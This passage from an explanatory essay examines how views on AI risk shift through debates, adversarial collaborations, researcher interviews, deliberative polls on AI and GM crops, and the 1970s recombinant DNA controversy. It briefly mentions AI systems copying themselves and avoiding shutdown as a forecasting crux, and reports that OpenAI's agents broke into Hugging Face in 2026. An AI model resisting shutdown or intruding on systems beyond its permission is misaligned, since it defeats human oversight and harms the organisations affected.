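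In June 2026, Shapira debated a series of challengers before a live audience in Berkeley. The audience voted only on when to replace one challenger with the next (Shapira, in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*). Yudkowsky took part in a $10,000 debate against an anonymous AI director that spring, and the reactions Shapira discussed afterwards included the YouTube comment "Five minutes in, already unhinged" (Shapira, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction*). Such comments come from viewers with strong opinions and don't show what those viewers believed beforehand. Shapira also says his show has changed minds, including that of the online commentator Destiny, who raised his estimate of the danger. Shapira was appealing for donations at the time, which gave him good reason to mention successes.

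### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes its 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in the field), and eleven were experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

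The two groups ended up almost as far apart as they had started. Among concerned participants, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. Among sceptics, it rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Harvard's, because the definition of catastrophe was much narrower. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which people lived comfortably under the permanent control of machines would not have counted.

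Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The fall from 25% to 20% was only partly a response to the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which they thought made a competent response more likely.

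Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

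Even a good crux can have a small expected effect, as one of the study's illustrations shows. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25%, and there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If the event happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her present estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

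The event would change her view a lot, but she thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, her estimate rises by less than five points. If she expected to be persuaded, she would already have changed her estimate.

The cruxes also showed what evidence each group found convincing. Theoretical arguments with several steps did not usually persuade sceptics, but they expected to worry more if real systems behaved dangerously. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without such behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was close to the demonstration the sceptics had in mind. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they change their minds as they predicted.

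Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a halving of the population, at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinctions that often followed when humans arrived among less intelligent animals.

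The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A debate may therefore reveal agreement about what to do even if it leaves the estimates unchanged. The study later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

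### Conversations with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to two leading AI conferences, and the other five were recommended. The invitation resembled one for an ordinary paid academic survey, and Gates deliberately didn't mention AI safety in it. This makes the sample less self-selected than the Harvard audience, although researchers could still decline.

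Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers could object to either, and they were fairly evenly split on whether each was valid. Many expected ordinary testing to catch any problems or designers to choose safe goals to begin with.

Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. Of those 82, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had taken some new action at work because of it (Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*). Even if the interview had no lasting effect on the other 15 researchers, the share reporting one would be about 43% of all 97.

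In the follow-up, the interviewer asked only whether there had been a lasting effect, which could mean greater concern, less concern or a new interest in the subject. Some researchers might have said yes out of politeness. There was no control group that had a conversation about something else, and some researchers would probably have changed their views that year anyway, as AI improved.

During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked (41%) said they had changed their mind about something. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed. But those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), which suggests they weren't just being polite. Some researchers may also have shifted on whether AI would ever match human abilities across the board. Thirty said at some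 point that it never would, but nine of them also estimated when it might, and in the four transcripts that Shermohammed and Gates checked, the estimate came later in the conversation.

People's stated intentions poorly predicted their actions. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023), none of those who took a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Gates also found that neither a researcher's initial sympathy for the arguments nor their forecast of when advanced AI would arrive predicted a lasting effect. People new to AI safety may have been affected more often, but there was too little data to be sure.

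### Why the results differ

What listeners already knew most plausibly explains how much their views changed. An argument can persuade a listener only once, and many people at Harvard were hearing parts of the case for the first time. After the Munk Debate, one of those who replied to von Wendt agreed more with LeCun and Mitchell but moved slightly towards Bengio, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell had made only points he already knew. For the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, which largely excluded anyone the usual arguments would easily have moved.

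An opponent's presence may affect the direction of the changes. Soares could answer each of Kestin's objections, whereas Tegmark and Bengio faced opponents who could respond to them. In AI Impacts' small first poll, estimates also tended to fall when counterarguments accompanied the argument. The audiences and questions differed too, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of an opponent. *Why They Disagree*, a study of AI-risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disagreements into those over definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A live audience can learn in an hour that two speakers define superintelligence differently, but it can't check a causal claim about how future systems will behave.

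More time did not produce more agreement, at least among people with settled views. How speakers use the time may matter more. The 13 minutes of questions at Harvard averaged about four seconds for each of the 180 people present, whereas Gates spent most of an hour on each researcher's own objections. Experiments on conspiracy theories support tailoring conversations in this way. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier work in which a personalised, evidence-based conversation with an AI substantially and durably weakened such beliefs. The new study found that the dialogues worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human. However, those conversations were about claims that available evidence contradicts, and no comparable evidence can settle whether a future superintelligence would be safe.

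Changing one's mind is harder for a scholar who has publicly defended a view for years than for an anonymous audience member, because the scholar may have to explain why she was wrong. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in various fields whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their beliefs or their opponent's. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but many came away with a more detailed view of when it held.

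A dispute in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to arrange a productive exchange between people with public positions. The writer Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about superintelligence, to a public debate. Pinker objected in an open letter that live debates were confrontational and did little to find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed and admitted that finding the truth had not been his purpose. He wanted to read Pinker's old statements back to him on stage, including doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve much further. Pinker would have had to defend or retract them in front of an audience. Alexander, who had called Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable, would have found it almost as hard to concede a point.

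## Organised deliberation, on AI and on genetically modified crops

Unlike speakers in a debate, who want to win, the organisers of a deliberative poll want to learn what ordinary people think after studying and discussing an issue. Researchers have run several such exercises on AI, and on average the participants came away more favourable to it. In 2003, however, members of the British public who spent two weeks considering genetically modified (GM) crops became more worried about them.

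### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s, and his laboratory at Stanford University has since run more than 150. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, invite those people to discuss the issue in small groups, and repeat the survey afterwards. The briefing material gives arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee has usually checked it for balance. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts. Many recent polls take place online, where Stanford's software manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have said little and intervenes if someone is abusive.

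At an ordinary public meeting, nobody knows what the audience thought beforehand, and people with strong opinions are more likely to come. Suppose 30% of a town's 10,000 residents oppose a new factory. If one in ten opponents attends the meeting but only one in fifty of the other residents does, 300 of the 440 people there, or 68%, will be opponents. Random invitations prevent campaigners from filling the room, and the first survey lets researchers see who changed their minds and whether attendees differed from those who stayed away.

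Some self-selection remains, because people can still decline. To show that deliberation caused a change, organisers also need a control group that answers both surveys. The best control group is people who also agreed to take part, because people willing to spend a day discussing public policy already differ from the general public.

Deliberation can bring people's opinions closer together as well as change the average opinion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) examined four large American polls and found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that earlier claims of this kind relied on face-to-face events, but three of these four polls took place online.

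Hewitt and colleagues also had 4,088 Americans talk to a chatbot, most of them about the same proposals. After about ten minutes, opinions had moved in broadly the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but the gap between the parties had not narrowed. Information alone may therefore explain some of the change in average opinion, but narrowing the gap may require conversation with people who disagree.

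### Three uses of AI in Norway

For *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) held a deliberative poll on whether Norwegian authorities should use AI in three kinds of decision. These were where to settle refugees, whom to release from prison on parole, and which people on sick leave the welfare agency, NAV, should invite to a meeting about returning to work. AI could help with the sick leave decision by predicting how long each person would be away. At the time, officials made all these decisions without AI.

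The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population and recruited 207, fewer than 1%. They held two online events, in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. According to Arnesen's policy brief *Enhancing public sector AI*, some participants discussed AI while the others discussed capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Both groups read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts during a five-hour event. If being consulted, or answering the same survey twice, had made people more agreeable towards AI, the carbon group should have changed too.

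It barely did. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means neither support nor opposition and 5 means "support somewhat". The figures come from the experiment's supplementary material, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

| Use of AI | 118 people who discussed AI | 89 people who discussed carbon capture | Difference between the changes |
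|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 to 5.22 | 4.19 to 4.26 | 0.88 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 to 5.17 | 4.00 to 4.06 | 0.80 |
| Deciding on parole | 3.58 to 4.49 | 3.49 to 3.42 | 0.97 |

Arnesen and colleagues' own statistical model gives slightly higher effects, from 0.85 to 1.00, all unlikely to be due to chance. (Judging by the averages, its labels for refugees and parole seem to be swapped.) The estimates are imprecise, and the effect for sick leave could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.4. Still, an effect of 0.9 is about 15% of the scale's range, while Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines on existential risk moved readers by about 6% of the range of the scale used in that study. Five hours of study is a much stronger treatment than five headlines.

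Arnesen writes that participants "were divided into two groups" but doesn't say how, so it matters whether the groups were alike at the start. The researchers compared them on age, sex, education, politics and trust, among other things, and found one significant difference, which was that people in the AI group said they knew slightly more about AI. That difference is too small to explain much, and the comparison of changes allows for different starting points.

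A larger problem is that the participants were better educated than the full group the researchers had selected (61% had higher education, compared with 37%) and more likely to have voted. Weighting the answers by age, sex and county made almost no difference, but these weights can't correct for differences in education or interest in public affairs.

Participants who discussed AI also rated their knowledge of it about 0.4 points higher afterwards on a five-point scale, while the carbon group's rating did not change. Arnesen and colleagues present this as experimental support for earlier studies that linked knowledge with approval of AI. The experiment shows that the event raised both, but it can't show that the knowledge produced the approval, because the same people also heard the experts' tone and each other's opinions. The researchers ran the final survey on the day of the event, when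 any such influence would be strongest. They also asked about support for particular uses, and someone can support those uses without becoming less afraid of AI.

### Meta's forums

In October 2023, Meta asked Stanford's laboratory to help run a much larger exercise on AI chatbots. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the purpose as adding public feedback to the expert advice the company already receives. Participants spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem, which sources they should use, whether they may remember past conversations, and whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with them.

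*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in weekend forums on chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and that another 1,108 answered the two surveys without attending. The polling company YouGov recruited both groups from panels that people volunteer for. Of the 16,344 panel members it interviewed, about a third were interested in a forum and fewer than one in ten attended. Chang and colleagues weighted the results and call them "generalizable to the general population". That seems too confident, because the participants had volunteered first for a panel and then for a forum.

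In all four countries, a larger share of participants said afterwards that AI had a positive impact.

| Share who said AI had a positive impact | Spain | Germany | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forum | 65.8% | 56.4% | 49.8% | 77.6% |
| After the forum | 74.6% | 61.0% | 54.4% | 81.7% |
| Rise in percentage points | 8.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Chang and colleagues did not compare these changes with the control group's, so the forum may not have caused all of them. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose by between 7 and 12 percentage points from one survey to the next, and finding a chatbot useful may by itself improve a person's view of AI.

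For the policy proposals, the organisers did compare participants with a control group. German participants became less willing to let chatbots seem as human as possible without telling the user, by 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But Germans who had not deliberated also became less willing, by 0.50 points. The forum's effect therefore seems to have been about 0.19 points, less than a third of what the organisers would have estimated without a control group.

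Chang and colleagues made 144 comparisons, covering 36 proposals in four countries, and 30 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The most consistent changes concerned privacy. Support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell in every country, and in Brazil it fell by 1.15 points more than in the control group. Support rose for allowing this when users know about it and can delete their history.

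Some of the German results are doubtful because the two groups already held different views before the deliberation. They differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, when chance would produce about two. Groups that start apart often move closer together on a second survey, because some of the original gap was due to chance. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, concerned whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country, and more than half of it came from a fall of 0.53 among people who had not attended.

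Participants had evidently learned about AI's drawbacks as well as its uses. Spain had the largest rise in the share who thought AI's impact was positive, but the share of Spanish participants who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data also rose, from 53% to 64%. The share who agreed that chatbots raise concerns about privacy rose from 66% to 74%.

Meta chose the countries and paid for a discussion of how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful systems. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers a further forum, held in October 2024, on how AI agents should act on a user's behalf. A company can learn a lot from such forums without asking people whether they want the product.

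### A Swiss citizens' assembly

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a small group partly by lot and ask it to write recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 people met for four days in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, had written to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to attend. A weighted lottery picked the final 40.

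At the end, 39 of them completed another questionnaire and reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI. The organisers mention no control group. They took care over balance, and participants gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But a professor at the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day, and one of the 20 proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among its examples. Participants could have reached that conclusion by themselves, but it would be more convincing if EPFL, as the host, had nothing to gain from it.

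The assembly is also the most relevant of these exercises to the fear of superintelligence. In the survey beforehand, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. None of the assembly's 20 proposals directly addresses the first of these concerns. The proposals cover a federal AI office, education, work, labels for human creations, copyright and cybercrime. However, the participants adopted the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves.

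### GM Nation?

British shops began selling GM tomato paste and cheese in the mid-1990s with little controversy. Public concern grew later in the decade, after soya arrived from North America with GM and conventional beans mixed, and this concern contributed to a long moratorium on growing GM crops commercially. In the summer of 2003, the government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? before deciding whether to allow such crops. *The origins of the debate*, from a book on GM Nation?, reports that ministers promised to take the debate's findings into account.

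Most of GM Nation? was open to anyone. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, six regional debates led to 400 to 700 local meetings, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms on paper and online. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, from the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch, reports that of the people who returned forms, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances, and 8% were happy to eat GM food.

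The biotechnology industry attacked these figures. McCarthy reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that a trade body claimed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The trade body had used cluster analysis, which groups forms with similar answers. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected the claim. Similar answers are weak evidence of orchestration, since people who oppose GM crops for the usual reasons would fill in the form in much the same way without coordinating.

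Self-selection could distort the result even if nobody organised the responses. To measure this, independent evaluators had the polling firm MORI interview 1,363 people, chosen to match the British population, in their homes soon after the debate. Of these, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about two in five did neither (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). People without a firm view were common in the population but had little reason to fill in a form.

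The 18-point gap between 54% and 36% does not measure the bias, because one question was about ever growing the crops and the other was about GM food. In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) made a fairer comparison with equivalent questions on risks and benefits. They concluded that the 36,557 open responses did not fully represent public opinion, which was more ambivalent. The survey of 1,363 people was therefore the better guide, even though a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with about half a point for one of 36,557.

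Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% of the same 1,363 people thought too little was known about long-term health effects, though 44% expected GM crops to benefit the environment and 56% expected them to help developing countries.

### The ten small groups

The organisers of GM Nation? also set up ten discussion groups, which excluded people who already knew a lot about the subject or were involved in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members were supposed to explore the issue in between. These groups show better than the open forms what happens when ordinary people learn about GM crops.

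Most members began without a fixed position. After two weeks, they were more convinced of some benefits, especially new medicines, but also more worried about risks, and they had become almost completely uncertain about GM food's long-term effect on health. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) summarised the official conclusion in its headline, and that conclusion is the reverse of what the deficit model predicts.

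The groups remained less hostile than the people who filled in forms. The groups wanted to delay commercial growing, while just over half of those who filled in forms wanted to rule it out for good. The organisers at first presented the groups as a control group that confirmed the open results, but Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged this in a letter to *Nature*. Their objection had some merit, because people who have spent two weeks on a subject no longer represent the wider public.

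No comparison group met twice to discuss something else, so news coverage may have contributed to the change. Ten groups is also a small sample. The official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, called the whole debate innovative but found important flaws in it. Many observers considered its £500,000 budget too small and its timetable of a couple of months too short.

### Why people warmed to AI but not to GM crops

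| | Norway, 2022 | Meta, 2023 | Switzerland, 2025 | GM groups, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Three uses in public services | Design of chatbots | AI in society | Growing GM crops commercially |
| Organiser or sponsor | Researchers | Meta, with Stanford | University AI centre | Government |
| Pending decision | None | Meta's own rules | None in particular | National policy |
| Control group | Yes | For policy proposals only | None mentioned | None |
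| View afterwards | More support for all three uses | More people called AI's impact positive | More favourable | More worried, but more aware of medical benefits |

One possible explanation is that the Norwegians judged particular uses, whereas the British groups judged a whole technology. The Norwegians could compare the software with the caseworker who does the job now. The British groups also became more favourable when they considered something specific, such as a medicine. But participants in the Meta and Swiss exercises became more positive about AI in general, so a narrow subject doesn't seem to be necessary for views to improve.

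Visible benefits explain less of people's support than one might expect. Few of the Norwegian participants could expect to benefit personally from software that helps decide on parole, yet support for it rose about as much as support for the other two uses. Many Britons expected GM crops to bring benefits but did not want farmers to plant them yet.

Differences in trust could well explain the contrast between Norway and Britain. Stefan Schmager, who studied reactions to AI in NAV's handling of sick leave, says in a University of Agder article that Norwegians' trust in the state surprised him most. In Britain, New Statesman (2003) wrote during the debate that people would now tend to believe the opposite of whatever ministers said about GM. Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, saw such scepticism as part of a long decline in deference to official judgement.

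The Meta forum is harder to explain. It left people more positive about AI, yet 83% of respondents in the Swiss survey had little or no trust in social media companies such as Meta to develop AI responsibly, and there is little reason to think Meta was popular elsewhere. Participants may have trusted Stanford, which ran the discussions, more than the company that paid for them.

Timing may also matter. In *Perceptions and Public Policy*, Pidgeon (2004) described "upstream" engagement, which means consulting people before a technology has important uses or has become controversial, but warned of significant challenges. GM Nation? came after years of argument, and the Norwegian poll came before most people had used a chatbot. But members of the British groups hardened their views despite starting without a fixed position, and the Swiss assembly met when AI was already a familiar subject of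 dispute.

The British groups were discussing a decision the government was about to make, and some participants in the wider debate suspected it had already decided. The Norwegians faced no such decision. On sick leave, the survey asked them whether NAV should "be open to" using AI, which commits nobody to anything. Someone who has just learned that a technology's long-term effects are uncertain can consistently be open to it and oppose introducing it next year, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. In both Spain and Britain, people came to see more benefits and more problems, and their overall answer then depended on what the organisers asked them to decide.

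The kind of answers available to participants probably made a difference too. People can get a clear answer about how a welfare agency will use a prediction, but if they ask what a new food will do to people's health over 40 years, they learn that nobody can be sure, and may reasonably end up more worried than before. These exercises differ in nearly every respect, so comparing them can't show which cause mattered most. An experiment could, for example by telling half the participants that a company had paid for the event and the other half that a university had.

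### Deliberation on superintelligence

None of these organisers made extinction or superintelligence the main subject, and exercises that do are rare at best. Participedia describes "alignment assemblies" that Taiwan's government commissioned, but they were about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* prints a conversation about whether AI could get out of control, but only among a few named participants. Interest in the format is growing. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) announced recommendations to the Scottish and British governments, and Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, asks which questions about AI are suited to an assembly.

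The Norwegian result should not be applied to extinction risk. Maria, the bookkeeper who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, could learn how NAV would use AI, approve of it, and have no reason to change her estimate. She could compare NAV's software with present practice and expect officials to withdraw it if it worked badly. There is no present practice to compare superintelligence with, and nobody could reverse extinction. The uncertainty about GM food's long-term effects is a closer parallel, but farmers in other countries had already been growing the crops for years.

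Balanced briefing material would be hard to write. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, the two sides' median estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 150 after eight weeks, so no single figure would seem fair to both. Organisers could present both estimates and the reasons for them, as a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, heard opposing experts on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The choice of topics would matter as much as how evenly they were covered. The Swiss participants heard experts and politicians on how AI works, data security and Swiss initiatives, and their proposals stayed close to those subjects.

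A useful experiment would include a control group, as the Norwegian study did, and ask separately about worry, policy and the likelihood of catastrophe. It would also need more people. With 207 participants, the Norwegian researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.7 to 0.9 points on their seven-point scale. Detecting an effect half that size with the same reliability would take about four times as many participants.

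## When the people who build a technology raise the alarm

The Cambridge board that heard opposing experts on recombinant DNA existed only because scientists working with the technology had raised the alarm first. In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. AI researchers and executives have also issued warnings since 2023, though most of them have kept developing AI.

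### Why an insider's warning carries weight

People would take a tobacco company more seriously if it called cigarettes deadly than if it called them safe. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people arguments about the courts that supposedly came from a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but when he argued against his own interest that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

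How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose Maria, who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, hears the head of an AI company say that AI could kill everyone. If she thinks there is a 30% chance he would say so if AI is on course to do that and a 2% chance if it isn't, the warning multiplies her odds by 15 and raises her estimate to about 63%. But if she suspects that the warning helps sell his product, and that there is a 20% chance he would give it even if AI were safe, her estimate rises only to about 14%.

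A company has two obvious reasons to exaggerate the danger of its technology. Saying that a system could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may attract investors. The company may also hope for rules that favour it. A large company can afford audits that would ruin a small competitor, and if it helps write a law, it can also keep the law weak.

Insiders can also be sincere and wrong. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies, so fear among the staff partly reflects who applied.

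### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

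In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new genes for toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the second copied DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to consider guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted the danger was hypothetical. Researchers appear to have obeyed the moratorium, although nobody could have punished them for ignoring it.

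The signatories risked falling behind competitors, which made their warning more credible. But they also had interests of their own. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the basic method, and Stanford applied for a patent on it that November. Scientists who regulate themselves may also hope to prevent lawmakers from doing it.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people attended, most of them biologists, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Many of the scientists disliked the idea of restrictions. On the third evening, the lawyers explained what might happen in court if an experiment injured somebody, which helped change the scientists' minds. The participants agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, including the use of weakened bacteria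 that could not survive outside a laboratory, but they continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments.

In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines based on these ideas. A university that broke them could lose its grants, so the scientists had accepted rules that someone else could enforce.

### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in an old building that had an ant problem. Two of its own biologists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, held public hearings in June and July 1976, where scientists argued with one another in front of a packed room and television cameras. Vellucci asked them to speak plainly and to say whether they could guarantee that nothing would go wrong, which no scientist could honestly do.

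The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it. The city also appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, including a structural engineer, a doctor, a nun who worked as a nurse and a man who ran a heating-oil business. None of them did research with recombinant DNA. They spent about four months hearing from both sides and staged a debate in the style of a trial.

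In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some additional rules. Universities would have to train staff, monitor their health, check whether bacteria escaped and include a community member on their safety committees. The board also held that the value of knowledge alone did not justify scientists exposing the public to a risk, and that informed citizens had to be willing to accept that risk. The council turned the recommendations into law the following month.

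### What lowered the alarm

Cambridge approved the research before the most influential safety evidence and the benefits appeared, so these are less likely to explain the city's decision. In June 1977, after the approval, specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received. In September 1978, Genentech announced that bacteria had produced human insulin, and American regulators did not approve the drug until 1982.

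Local control is therefore the best explanation for the city's early consent. Residents had stopped the research, questioned the researchers and set conditions, and the city could stop the research again. But the record consists mainly of votes and testimony, which show what officials decided but not how frightened residents were, and many residents may never have been very worried.

Safety evidence and the passing of time better explain why the issue faded nationally. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions. By then, laboratories had done thousands of experiments, and no one had traced an illness to any of them.

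Trust in a technology with a harmless record rests on evidence as well as habit. If 10,000 similar experiments cause no harm, a statistician can be 95% confident that the chance of harm per experiment is below about 3 in 10,000. This applies only if later experiments resemble the earlier ones, so years of harmless chatbots would not put a similar limit on the danger from a far more capable system.

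Commercial hopes probably also influenced the decision to ease the rules. The historian Susan Wright argued that scientists and policymakers declared the matter settled on rather narrow evidence, under pressure from competition and from biologists who feared legislation. She thought the discussion at Falmouth focused on epidemics and gave less weight to the danger to laboratory workers. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter and attacked the restrictions. His new view would also make his colleagues' work easier, so it should count for less than his original warning.

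### The criticism of Asilomar

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. This narrowed a broad question about a new power over life to one about laboratory accidents, which biologists were well qualified to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, has criticised the later use of Asilomar as a model because it lets scientists decide which dangers are realistic and leaves the public to react.

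Berg defended the narrow agenda by saying that the participants had only a few days. In 2008, he also claimed that the scientists had won the public's trust by raising the problem themselves and letting journalists watch. He offered no measurements of that trust, and the Cambridge hearings, held only 16 months after Asilomar, suggest that any such trust was limited. Many people in Cambridge evidently wanted a say in the decision as well as an honest warning.

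### Warnings from AI companies

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Unlike the biologists' letter, the statement included no request to stop any work, so executives could sign it and continue developing AI.

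In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development. Two months later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both used the phrase in its title.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, publicly resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote on 8 September that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than they did to the press. He also suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, so it was unfair for one reply, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, to accuse him of offering "zero solutions".

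Coxon had more to lose than a typical executive who issues a warning. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. His warning was a well-informed opinion about the future rather than a disclosure of misconduct. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and he told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He worried about what the pressure to win would lead to.

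A single resignation would prove little without his reasons. If each of 1,000 employees had a 0.5% chance of quitting in alarm over a danger that did not exist, the chance of at least one such resignation would be:

1 − 0.995<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 99%.

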